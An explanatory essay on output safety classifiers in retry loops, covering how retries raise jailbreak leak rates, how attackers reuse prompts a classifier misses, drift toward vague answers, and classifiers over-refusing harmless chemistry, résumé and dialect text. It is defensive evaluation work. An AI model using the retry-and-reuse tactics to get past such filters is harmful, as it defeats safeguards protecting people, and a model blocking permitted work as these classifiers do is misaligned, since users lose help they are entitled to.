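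You can't tell which column applies from a system's overall rate of harmful drafts. If 1% of drafts are harmful on every prompt, the system leaks on about 0.05% of requests even with unlimited retries. But suppose 1% of prompts are jailbreaks like the one in the table and the rest never produce harm. The overall rate of harmful drafts is still about 1%, and a single attempt still leaks on about 0.05% of requests, but unlimited retries raise the leak rate to 0.83%.

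The rate at which a filter misses harmful text is easy to underestimate. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) measured a filter meant to reject text in which someone is injured, and estimated that about 3 in 100,000 accepted texts were harmful. Further training on adversarial examples brought the estimate to 2.2 in 100,000, which was not a noticeable difference. The paper warns that its estimate is too low if the filter misses harmful text more often on the prompts most likely to lead to injury. The data contained very few misses, so a handful of unseen ones on risky prompts could mean the true rate is much higher.

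People can check the arithmetic on mathematical reasoning problems, where they can verify whether an accepted solution is right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted solutions that are wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the chance that the model solves the problem, ε the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong solution, and ρ the overall pass rate. Human experts rechecked a sample of accepted solutions and found that a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts.

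An evaluation can also miss every leak if it uses the same classifier as the loop, because every answer that the loop accepts will pass again. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same problem in programming. The study used one set of tests to accept programs and a more thorough set to grade them. According to the paper, using the same tests for both would have hidden its main finding, a lasting gap between perfect and imperfect verifiers.

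### When drafts share the same mistakes

The table assumes that drafts are independent and that the classifier has the same 5% chance of missing each harmful one. Independence is reasonable when the loop gives the model no feedback. The assumption about the classifier is much less reasonable, since drafts for one prompt tend to be similar, and a classifier that misses one harmful draft may well miss the next.

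At the opposite extreme, the classifier misses every harmful draft on 5% of jailbreak prompts and catches every one on the rest. A single attempt still lets a harmful answer through on 4.95% of jailbreaks, but retrying doesn't increase that figure, because on the prompts where the classifier works, the loop can only end with a harmless answer or none. This is better on average, but someone who finds one of the prompts the classifier misses gets a harmful answer 99% of the time and can keep using that prompt. Real classifiers presumably fall between the two extremes.

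The effect of retrying on false positives also depends on whether the classifier's errors are random or tied to the prompt, but here random errors are the better case. If the classifier flags a random 2% of harmless drafts, a second attempt gets through for 98% of the people affected. If it flags every answer to 2% of harmless prompts, retrying uses more computing power and helps nobody. Llama Guard's scores for blank replies varied with the question, which suggests that at least some errors are tied to the prompt.

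The evidence of clustering is stronger for another kind of checker. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check whether an AI agent has completed a task. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task, correct or not, so retrying would not help there. But each task has its own verifier, so one badly written program can reject every attempt at a task. A single safety classifier that covers all prompts should show less clustering.

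### Answers can drift and still read well

Now suppose that someone asks how much of a common painkiller is too much. The model's answers are of three kinds, and the classifier is far more likely to flag the specific ones:

| Kind of answer | Share of first drafts | Share flagged | Share after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, with amounts | 70% | 90% | 19% |
| General advice | 25% | 2% | 67% |
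| Refusal | 5% | 0% | 14% |

Each draft is accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.365, so the loop needs 2.7 drafts on average. Specific answers make up 0.07/0.365, or about 19%, of accepted drafts.

The model wrote each returned answer from beginning to end without interference, so the answers need not read badly, and perplexity might not change.

Diversity scores could miss the change too. Before filtering, two independent answers are of the same kind 55.5% of the time, and afterwards 50.6% of the time. By that measure the answers have become slightly more varied, although most people no longer get what they asked for. (The wording may well become more alike if general advice relies on stock phrases, but the arithmetic can't settle that.)

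A retry limit makes the result worse for this user. If the system shows a stock refusal after three flagged drafts, 26% of requests get one. Including refusals the model writes itself, about 36% of requests get a refusal and only 14% get a specific answer.

The size of the drift depends on the gap between the flag rates. If the classifier flagged 20% of the specific answers instead of 90%, they would still make up 65% of the result. So a classifier with a low false positive rate across all traffic could leave most conversations almost unchanged and still remove nearly every direct answer on a few subjects.

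### Why filtering word by word gives different text

The calculations so far apply to loops that check whole answers. Checking each word instead changes the odds, as the three-digit strings showed, and in prose the change can be large. Suppose half of the model's answers to the painkiller question begin "The limit is", and the classifier would flag 90% of them. The other half begin "Ask a pharmacist", and the classifier would flag 10% of those.

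A word-by-word filter allows both openings, because neither breaks a rule and each can still lead to an acceptable answer. Each opening therefore keeps its 50% share, and the filter acts only when the model reaches a forbidden word. A filter on whole answers checks complete drafts instead. Of all drafts, 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% open with "The limit is" and pass, while 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% open with "Ask a pharmacist" and pass. "The limit is" therefore opens only 5/50 = 10% of the answers that pass.

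This is one way that filtering can produce strained text. With the word-by-word filter, half of all answers begin with words that lead up to a number, and the filter then blocks nearly every natural way to give one. The model has to finish the sentence in a way it would otherwise rarely choose, perhaps "The limit is something to discuss with your doctor". Whole-answer filtering returns such an answer a fifth as often, because it usually discards the opening along with the ending. It produces fewer awkward sentences but gives more people the general advice.

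To match whole-answer filtering, a word-by-word system has to weight each candidate word by the chance that the finished answer will pass:

new probability of word w ∝ p(w | text so far) × Z(text so far + w)

where Z is now the acceptance probability from that point onwards. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) shows that word-level filtering is exact when it uses this expected future acceptance, but notes that computing it is usually infeasible. It would mean adding up every possible continuation of every candidate word. Classifier-guided decoding uses a formula of the same form, so it would avoid the distortion if its classifier predicted future acceptance perfectly.

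Prediction errors compound over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and *c* is forbidden. A perfect verifier would leave *a* and *b* equally common. If the verifier instead overrates any text ending in *a* by 10%, *a* comes up 52.4% of the time at each step. This adds only two or three extra *a*'s over 100 letters, which is hard to notice because chance alone often adds as many. The excess grows to 238 over 10,000 letters, nearly five times the usual random variation.

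Word-by-word filtering also gives no guidance if the verifier's score always lags one word behind the text, because every candidate for the next word then gets the same score. The score can still show that the last word was a mistake, but the system has to be able to go back and change it.

The results also depend on how many tokens the system erases before it continues. Botta and colleagues took unfinished strings of brackets that stopped exactly where their model had gone wrong, erased the last few tokens once, and let the model continue. It completed 33.1% of the strings correctly with nothing erased, 36.6% with one token erased, 59.1% with four and 79.0% with eight. The problem had often begun several tokens before the visible error, as in the painkiller answer that goes wrong at "The limit is".

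### Correcting the distortion

One remedy is to write several drafts in parallel and let the promising ones replace the others, a method called sequential Monte Carlo. Suppose there are 100 drafts of the painkiller answer, of which about 50 begin "The limit is" and 50 "Ask a pharmacist". If the next word decides whether the text is acceptable, the filter blocks 90% of the probability after "The limit is" and 10% after "Ask a pharmacist". The software weights each draft by the share of probability the filter left, which is 0.1 for "The limit is" and 0.9 for "Ask a pharmacist". It then draws 100 new drafts from the old ones in proportion to those weights. On average, 10 of them begin "The limit is" and 90 "Ask a pharmacist", the same split as in whole-answer filtering.

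Calculating the weights exactly seems to require checking every word in the vocabulary at every step, which is far too slow if each check runs a classifier. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a way to draw a permitted word and get a correction factor without checking the whole vocabulary.

The method still needs many drafts if trouble appears late, because by then most of the surviving drafts may share the same bad opening. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, add a form of look-ahead. They train a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model, and use it to estimate how likely a partial draft is to reach a permitted ending. Their tests included writing database queries in the SQL language with Llama-3.1-8B:

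| Parallel drafts | Word-by-word blocking | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% correct | 56.2% correct |
| 4 | 65.4% correct | 67.9% correct |
| 8 | 67.2% correct | 69.1% correct |

Moving from one draft to eight helped more than the look-ahead did, and with a single draft the look-ahead made results slightly worse. In a separate timing test, the look-ahead slowed generation by a factor of 3 to 10, compared with 1.08 for plain blocking. The bigger obstacle for safety is that the method needs a rule a simple machine can check by reading from left to right. A ban on helping someone hurt their neighbour can't be checked that way, unlike the grammar of a database query.

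Rohatgi and colleagues work with a single draft and make backtracking random. At each step, their method, VGB, can either add a word or delete the last one. The chance of adding a given word depends on the language model's probability for it and the verifier's score for the resulting text, while the chance of deleting depends on the verifier's score for the current text. These chances are balanced so that, if VGB runs for long enough and the check on the finished text is exact, the results follow the same distribution as whole-answer filtering, even though the scores along the way are imperfect. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the text's length. This is a lot for a long answer, but whole-answer filtering can need far more when acceptable answers are rare.

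The closest test to ordinary prose used a small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". Under this rule, word-by-word blocking can easily leave a model with no natural way to continue. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of sentences for coherence and preferred those from VGB to those from word-by-word blocking across a broad range of settings. A larger Qwen model also assigned the VGB sentences higher probability. This is fairly direct evidence that the distortion makes text worse, beyond the effect of the rule itself. When VGB wrote test cases for a Python function, their lengths were closer to the correct mix than with word-by-word rejection, but the share of distinct test cases was almost the same (37.4% against 37.0%). Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly required extra computation. They didn't test harmful content, and the theory's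 strongest guarantee relies on an exact final check that no safety classifier provides.

### Choosing the threshold, retry limit and last resort together

In the earlier table, a second attempt cuts the share of ordinary prompts with no passing answer from 2.9% to 0.09%, but it also nearly doubles the leaks on jailbreaks. Further attempts add more leaks and can help only the remaining 0.09% of ordinary prompts.

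Repeated flags are also evidence that the prompt is a jailbreak. If 1% of prompts are jailbreaks like the one in the table and the rest are ordinary, a prompt whose first draft is flagged has a 24% chance of being a jailbreak. After two flags in a row, the chance is 91%, so another retry mostly gives an attacker another attempt. However, the 91% figure assumes that the classifier's errors on different drafts are independent. If the classifier always flags answers to a particular harmless prompt, that prompt would look the same as an attack.

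The system's response when every draft is flagged can matter more than the retry limit. With a limit of four drafts, 78% of jailbreaks end with all four flagged. If the system then shows a stock refusal, the leak rate stays at 18%. If it instead returns the flagged draft with the lowest score, the leak rate rises to about 96%, because nearly all of those drafts are harmful.

A stricter threshold can work better with retries than a lenient one without them. Suppose that lowering the threshold lets the classifier catch 99% of harmful answers but makes it flag 10% of harmless ones. This looks unacceptable if every flag blocks an answer. With up to three attempts and a stock refusal at the end, the comparison changes:

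| Setting | Ordinary prompts with no passing answer | Jailbreaks that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold, one attempt | 2.9% | 4.95% |
| Lenient threshold, two attempts | 0.09% | 9.6% |
| Strict threshold, three attempts | 0.13% | 2.9% |

The strict setting lets through less harmful output than either lenient one. It leaves almost no ordinary prompt unanswered and needs only 1.12 drafts on average to answer one. But it discards five times as many harmless drafts, which strengthens any drift towards general answers. It also depends heavily on the classifier's errors being independent across attempts. If the classifier wrongly flags the same 10% of ordinary prompts every time, about 10% of ordinary users get a refusal after three attempts.

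A developer can estimate all this from logs by drawing several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, scoring them, and simulating each setting. The scores need to be grouped by prompt, because an average over all drafts doesn't show whether errors cluster on certain prompts. Watts and Sokol took a similar approach for their voting panel, enumerating combinations of panel size and rejection limit and discarding any that another combination beat on both cost and failure rate. When they assumed all bad drafts were equally easy to catch, each tenfold cut in failures cost 3.5 times as much as an unchecked answer. That figure rose to 13.4 times once they allowed for bad drafts that checkers tended to approve.

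The best threshold can also depend on how many corrections the system is allowed. Botta and colleagues achieved 71.4% on Python test cases by backtracking only when the verifier gave the text less than a 10% chance of being right. With a 50% cut-off, they achieved 67.6%, probably because the system used up its four corrections on doubtful cases.

### Putting a price on harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, replace the threshold with a price, so that usefulness counts as well as safety. Their method, LARA, uses one model to score an answer's helpfulness, r, and another to score its harmfulness, c. The system draws several answers and returns the one with the highest value of

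r − λc

where λ is the price of harm. Suppose a specific answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm score of 2, while a vague one has a helpfulness of 1 and a harm score of −1. At a price of 0.5 the specific answer wins by 2 to 1.5. At a price of 1 the vague answer wins by 2 to 1.

The developer sets the penalty on harm, λ, indirectly by choosing a harm budget, which is the highest acceptable average harm score. The method's name comes from Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for turning a limit on one quantity into a penalty when maximising another. To find the penalty, Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts and scored them all. For each trial value of λ, the software weights every answer by exp((r − λc)/β), where β controls how far the system may move from the model's original distribution, and computes the weighted average harm. These weights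 play the same role as a(y) in the filtered distribution, except that they vary smoothly. Raising λ can never raise the average harm, so the software can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of 20 answers, show what a tighter budget costs. Lower harm scores are safer.

| Harm budget | Price of harm (λ) | Average harm score achieved |
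|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No price is high enough | |

At a budget of −3, the weight on safety is zero because the most helpful answers already meet the budget. Between −4.25 and −4.50 the weight rises tenfold, and by then helpfulness hardly affects which answer is chosen. This shows, before deployment, roughly where filtering reaches its limit and only a different model would help. The system beat most budgets by about 0.13. Chittepu and colleagues treat the calculation as exact for methods that choose among whole answers, but picking the best of 20 only approximates the weighted distribution, which may explain the gap.

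They tested the method on 1,024 prompts and used separate models to score helpfulness and harm. With a harm penalty of 0.6, it gave the best trade-off between the two of any method that left the language model unchanged. Safe-RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. A penalty of zero produced very harmful answers, while a penalty of 2 reduced helpfulness with little gain in safety. Methods that applied the same penalty word by word produced less helpful answers than the original model. For those methods the penalty is only a rule of thumb, because applying it exactly would require knowing how likely the finished answer is to be accepted, a problem other word-level filters share.

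GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, rated the best-of-20 answers almost the same at all three settings. Chittepu and colleagues argue that it merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. This is plausible, since its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. But the scoring models come from the same line of research as the data used to train LARA's scorers, so both may reflect the same definition of harm. A difference that an outside judge doesn't detect may also matter little to users.

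LARA also limits only average harm, so a few terrible answers can stay within the limit if many others are very safe. The weight it gives to harm may be wrong if real prompts differ from the calibration set. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating the weight on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using a value near the top of the resulting range. Even then, the system returns the highest-scoring draft when all 20 are harmful, so a developer would still need a threshold and a stock refusal.

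## Which harmless texts do safety classifiers flag?

Retrying does little to help a person whose subject or wording sets off the classifier every time. So it matters which harmless texts a classifier flags, and its average false positive rate doesn't show that.

*Legilimens* (2024), a paper on content moderation, tested the OpenAI moderation service of the time on eight sets of texts. On one set, the service flagged 55% of the harmless texts and missed under 1% of the harmful ones, while on another it flagged no harmless texts but missed 87% of the harmful ones. The false positive rate averaged 17% across the eight sets, but only one set had a rate close to that average.

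### False positives in real conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic looked for its classifiers' mistakes in conversations on its chatbot, Claude.ai. The tool, also called Clio, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, then groups conversations by topic and titles each group. For this study, a model also rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seemed. If the classifiers often flagged a group but the model rated its conversations as harmless, the flags were probably false positives.

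Several of these groups consisted of everyday conversations. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, possibly because résumés contain a lot of personal information and Anthropic's policy bans targeting and tracking people. They also flagged programming questions that touched on security or networking, conversations about choosing profile pictures, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, which are mostly lists of weapons and damage.

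A job applicant can't easily avoid this kind of error, since a résumé without personal details isn't much use.

The same classifiers also missed a lot of text they should have flagged. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Making the classifiers less sensitive overall would help the job applicants but cause even more of this text to be missed.

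Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as the truth, so some of these "errors" may be the model's mistakes. Across groups, the average rating and the flag rate correlated at 0.71, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Clio also can't find rare patterns, and the study gives no overall false positive rate. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much harmless text gets flagged, though it is good evidence about which kinds do.

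### Chemistry questions

Anthropic later built classifiers for a much narrower job, stopping its models from helping people make chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of rules about which subjects the model may and may not discuss. The rules forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications.

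The researchers generate the training data from the rules. A language model that will answer anything writes questions on each subject in the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers have these texts translated and rephrased for variety, and add ordinary harmless texts from contractors. They then fine-tune one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as a model writes them.

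Adding examples of permitted subjects to the list improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40% at the same limit on false positives. In early trials, the researchers could also reduce false positives by finding subjects that one version wrongly refused, adding them to the list as permitted, and training again.

The classifiers performed worse when they were trained from a model that already had safety training. Sharma and colleagues think such a model retains the definition of harm it learned earlier. For example, it may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful when the rules concern only chemical weapons.

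An early prototype, built to cover a wider range of weapons, would have been unusable in a real product because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The chemical weapons version was much better. It blocked 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. But the rate was very different for people who asked about chemistry:

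| Texts | Added refusals or false positives |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science | 26.05% |

The false positive rate on GPQA is 17 times the rate on MMLU, although both are exams and neither includes requests for help making weapons. An overall average can hide this difference. If 1% of conversations were as hard for the classifiers as GPQA chemistry, they would add 0.26 percentage points to the refusal rate, about two thirds of the total increase, while refusals would barely rise in the other 99%.

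Exam questions aren't a random sample of what chemists ask, so 26% may be too high for a working chemist. In the WildChat conversations, which are closer to normal use, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. That 3.4% is still nine times the increase for the average user.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers flag hard chemistry because they aren't capable enough in the subject. To test this, they trained classifiers of different sizes and compared them at the same robustness, 20%. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions from both exams, so limited capability is at least part of the problem. However, 20% is far below the 95% of attacks that the finished system blocked, and the benefit of size could be different at a stricter setting.

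Biology filters can make the same sort of mistake. The question "What is protein?" triggered one in Claude Fable 5 the day after Anthropic announced the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

### Identity terms and dialect

Toxicity classifiers had a similar problem long before anyone attached them to chatbots. They learn from comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, and the names of groups that are often abused appear frequently in the abusive ones. Suppose the word "gay" appears in 2% of the abusive comments and 0.2% of the harmless ones. A classifier that considers only individual words will raise its estimated odds of abuse tenfold whenever the word appears, even when people use it about themselves.

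Dixon and colleagues devised a simple test for bias in classifiers, using template sentences in which only the identity term changes. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) used these templates, along with real texts, to audit commercial moderation services. The strongest negative bias was against terms for LGBTQ+ people, in every sample and on every service. The identity term made less difference when the rest of the sentence had a high toxicity score, so the bias most affects people whose sentences are otherwise harmless.

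Newer language models can make the same mistake. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general-purpose models to moderate about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks. In one text, someone described coming out to their parents as very hard but also freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not.

Audits disagree about whether classifiers are consistently biased. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes earlier work on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from a Google sister company. One study found that it systematically flagged too much text from LGBTQIA+ communities and too much counter-speech, which argues against hate. Another set of tests found occasional excess flags for particular groups but no systematic bias. Both findings could be right, since the result depends a lot on which sentences the researchers choose.

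Dialect is harder to test because there is no single word to swap. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that studies by Davidson and colleagues (2017) and Sap and colleagues (2019) found that moderation systems flag African American English as offensive. It also cites research that attributes these flags to surface features, such as spelling and grammar, that happened to correlate with the "offensive" label in the training data.

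*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds that the extra flags appear even when a text doesn't mention race. It also describes an experiment in which language models portrayed African Americans positively when the text named their race, but negatively when only the dialect implied it. A developer who tests a classifier by swapping identity terms could therefore miss that it penalises a dialect.

Hu's benchmark doesn't break down errors by dialect. The closest recent measurement concerns reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective API on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% counted as reclaimed uses.

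WildGuard flagged all of the reclaimed uses and nearly all of the hateful ones, so on these posts it did little more than detect the slur. On the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, almost every system agreed with the human judges less often than expected by chance.

The test is a bit unfair to the classifiers. The judges were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but WildGuard had only the text. WildGuard was also designed for chatbot conversations, not social media posts. But in practice, moderation systems often have no information about the author either, so people who use these words among themselves would still have their posts flagged.

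### Checking suspicious texts twice

If a single flag triggers a refusal, the classifier has to be both sensitive and accurate, which takes a lot of compute. It takes less compute to check everything with a simple classifier and send only the suspicious texts to a better one. As Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains, the first classifier can then produce many false positives without annoying users, because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal.

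*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built this way. The first check, which takes little compute, is a probe, a small calculation on the internal numbers that the language model already produces as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the answer together with its prompt, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to flag the answer.

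In December 2025, the researchers tested this on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the exchanges sent to the second check passed. The system needed 3.5% of the computing power of the older design, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

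How much a second check helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. Suppose the first flags 5% of harmless texts and the second flags 1%. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.05% of harmless texts. If the first also flags every harmless text that the second flags, the combined rate is 1%, the same as using the second check alone, and the first only saves money. Both checks would then flag the same harmless texts every time, perhaps those about advanced chemistry. Requiring two flags also lets more harmful texts through, since two independent checks that each catch 95% of them will both catch only about 90%.

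Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. They measured this on attacks, though, so it doesn't show that the errors on harmless texts are independent. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged a larger number of harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, even though they were all set to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

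The new design refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% listed for the older design in the new paper's table. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87%, but that starts from a 0.38% rate measured on an older model and a system with different rules, using a sample of only 5,000 conversations. A two-stage version without the probe had an even lower rate of 0.036%, which suggests that the probe mainly reduced computing costs and blocked more attacks.

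The 0.05% includes both correct and false flags, although Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, but it could be lower.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds. The probe classifies texts whose scores are clearly high or clearly low, and a language model classifies those in between. Widening the range between the thresholds gives more texts a second check but takes more compute.

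A person can do the second check instead. When Hu simulated sending the least confident half of the decisions to a reviewer, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7%, because that model made many of its mistakes with high confidence, so they never reached the reviewer.

### Do precision and recall have to trade off?

People often say that a safety filter can have fewer false positives or fewer misses, but not both. For one classifier with fixed scores, this is mostly true. If R is its recall, F its false positive rate and π the share of texts that are harmful, then

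precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Raising the threshold flags fewer texts, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, because the number of harmless texts flagged tends to fall by a larger proportion than the number of harmful ones.

Raising the threshold can also lower precision if many of the highest-scoring texts are harmless. Suppose a classifier flags 80 hateful posts and 20 harmless posts that use reclaimed slurs, for a precision of 80%. If a higher threshold leaves 10 of each, precision drops to 50%. Recall drops too, because the classifier now misses 70 hateful posts that it flagged before.

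Changing a safety classifier's rules can work much like changing its threshold. Google's ShieldGemma scores a text against a written policy, and Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate it. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones. The F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mostly because the original scores had been too high. They conclude that the new wording didn't help the classifier tell the two uses apart and could make it miss more hate. That may be slightly too harsh, since the scores for reclaimed uses fell about twice as far.

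The trade-off doesn't have to hold across different classifiers. The table shows four of the models Hu tested. The last two columns apply the formula above to two sets of texts, one in which half are harmful and one in which 1 in 100 is.

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Precision, half harmful | Precision, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 69% | 2.2% |
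| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 83% | 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 82% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 89% | 7.7% |

Hu writes that lower false positive rates come with higher miss rates across models. This is generally true, but there are exceptions. Qwen2.5-32B does better than Mistral-7B on both kinds of error, and GPT-5.4-mini flags about as few harmless texts as OLMo-2-7B but misses far less harm. Hu ran Qwen2.5-32B only once, with a mixture of settings, and left both it and GPT-5.4-mini out of the main ranking, but these gaps are large. A developer who assumes this tradeoff is unavoidable might keep adjusting the threshold of a poor classifier when a better one would reduce both errors.

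The four specialised safety classifiers that Hu tested had lower false positive rates than the average general-purpose model. But ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful texts, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm, and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%.

Giving classifiers more context can also help. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's older design, which checked prompts and answers separately, with a classifier that read each answer alongside its prompt. The share of production traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one, about half the rate. The newer design seems to have reduced both false refusals and missed attacks, although it used 50% more compute.

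I would put more weight on the drop in refusals than on the drop in weaknesses.

The attackers found so few that the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, they would find two or fewer in 226,000 attempts about one time in five. The new design also used a larger model to read the answers, so context may not explain all of the improvement.

Clearer definitions help less than context, because they don't show who wrote the post. When Chance and Chang gave six systems fuller explanations of reclaimed and hateful use, four got better at recognising reclaimed slurs and two got worse.

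In a retry loop, a classifier that reads the prompt also has a drawback, because the question can make it more likely to flag every draft, as happened when Llama Guard scored blank replies. Checking only the answer would make some harmless drafts more likely to pass, but it would miss answers that are harmful only in light of the question.

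## Does filtering at the output make text less fluent or less varied?

People who ask about subjects that set off the classifier get regenerated answers far more often than others do, so it matters whether those answers are worse. In experiments that don't change the model's weights, discarding whole answers has mostly done little harm to fluency, though one study found a clear loss, especially for African-American English. Steering the model word by word harms fluency more, and the harm grows with the strength of the steering. These experiments offer much less evidence about variety.

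### Why discarding drafts rarely produces bad prose

A loop that discards whole drafts can only return text that the model wrote in the ordinary way, which puts a ceiling on the damage. For a given prompt, suppose that a share b of the model's drafts have some defect, such as garbled grammar, and that the loop draws N drafts on average before it stops. A defective answer can reach the user only if the model wrote at least one defective draft, so

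share of returned answers with the defect ≤ b × N

If 2% of drafts are garbled and the loop generates an average of two drafts per answer, at most 4% of the returned answers are garbled, even if the classifier passes garbled drafts more often than others. This limit holds for any classifier and any threshold, and for loops that return the least bad draft when none passes.

The same formula sets only a loose limit on a defect that is already common. In the painkiller example, 25% of first drafts gave general advice and the loop needed 2.7 drafts on average, so general advice could make up at most 68% of answers after retries. The actual share was 67%. Filtering can therefore hardly make a fluent model's text ungrammatical, but it can easily make vague answers usual where they were once occasional.

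Steering has no such ceiling, because it changes the probabilities themselves and can push the model into text that it would almost never write.

### A filter with up to four drafts

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared a whole-answer filter with two other ways of making a model less toxic. The model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on a large collection of web pages. It continued a given text and had not been trained to answer questions or refuse them.

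The filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first one that scored below 0.01 for toxicity on a classifier built from BERT, a small language model from 2018. If none scored that low, it returned the one with the lowest score. The second approach was to remove toxic documents from the training data and retrain the model. The third was PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activations before each token.

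The researchers drew 25 continuations for each of 100,000 text openings taken from the web (10,000 for PPLM, which is slow). They scored the results with Perspective API instead of the BERT classifier because the filter itself used BERT. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5, followed by human judges' ratings, where 1 is best.

| System | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Comprehensible | Consistent with the prompt | Grammatical |
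|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 87% | 44% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Filter on whole continuations | 31% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Strictest filter on the training data | 41% | 17% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The two toxicity columns look for the worst of 25 attempts, so they are much higher than the rate for a single continuation. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, 87% would correspond to about 8% of single continuations, and 31% to about 1.5%. (The true averages are higher, because some prompts are riskier than others.)

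The filter on whole continuations reduced toxicity more than either alternative by itself and changed none of the three quality ratings by more than 0.01. The judges also found its text less toxic, so the improvement wasn't just an artefact of the automatic score.

However, the quality ratings would probably not show that prose had become slightly duller, although they would reveal gibberish. At least three people rated each of 300 texts per system, and they could only answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to each question. A fairly small model from 2021 got 0.98 for comprehensibility, which suggests lenient judging and leaves almost no room to detect a difference between systems. With 300 texts, a drop of two or three points in consistency could also be due to chance.

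PPLM's ratings are inflated because Welbl and colleagues removed its degenerate samples, which kept repeating the same words, before the judges rated the output. A product built on PPLM would need to filter its output in the same way.

### When a high score no longer means toxic

After strong filtering, the judges considered most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 harmless. With both filters on, a description of a pale ale with "a hint of spiciness" scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95. These texts may have scored high because words like "spiciness" and "bass" contain the letters of an insult.

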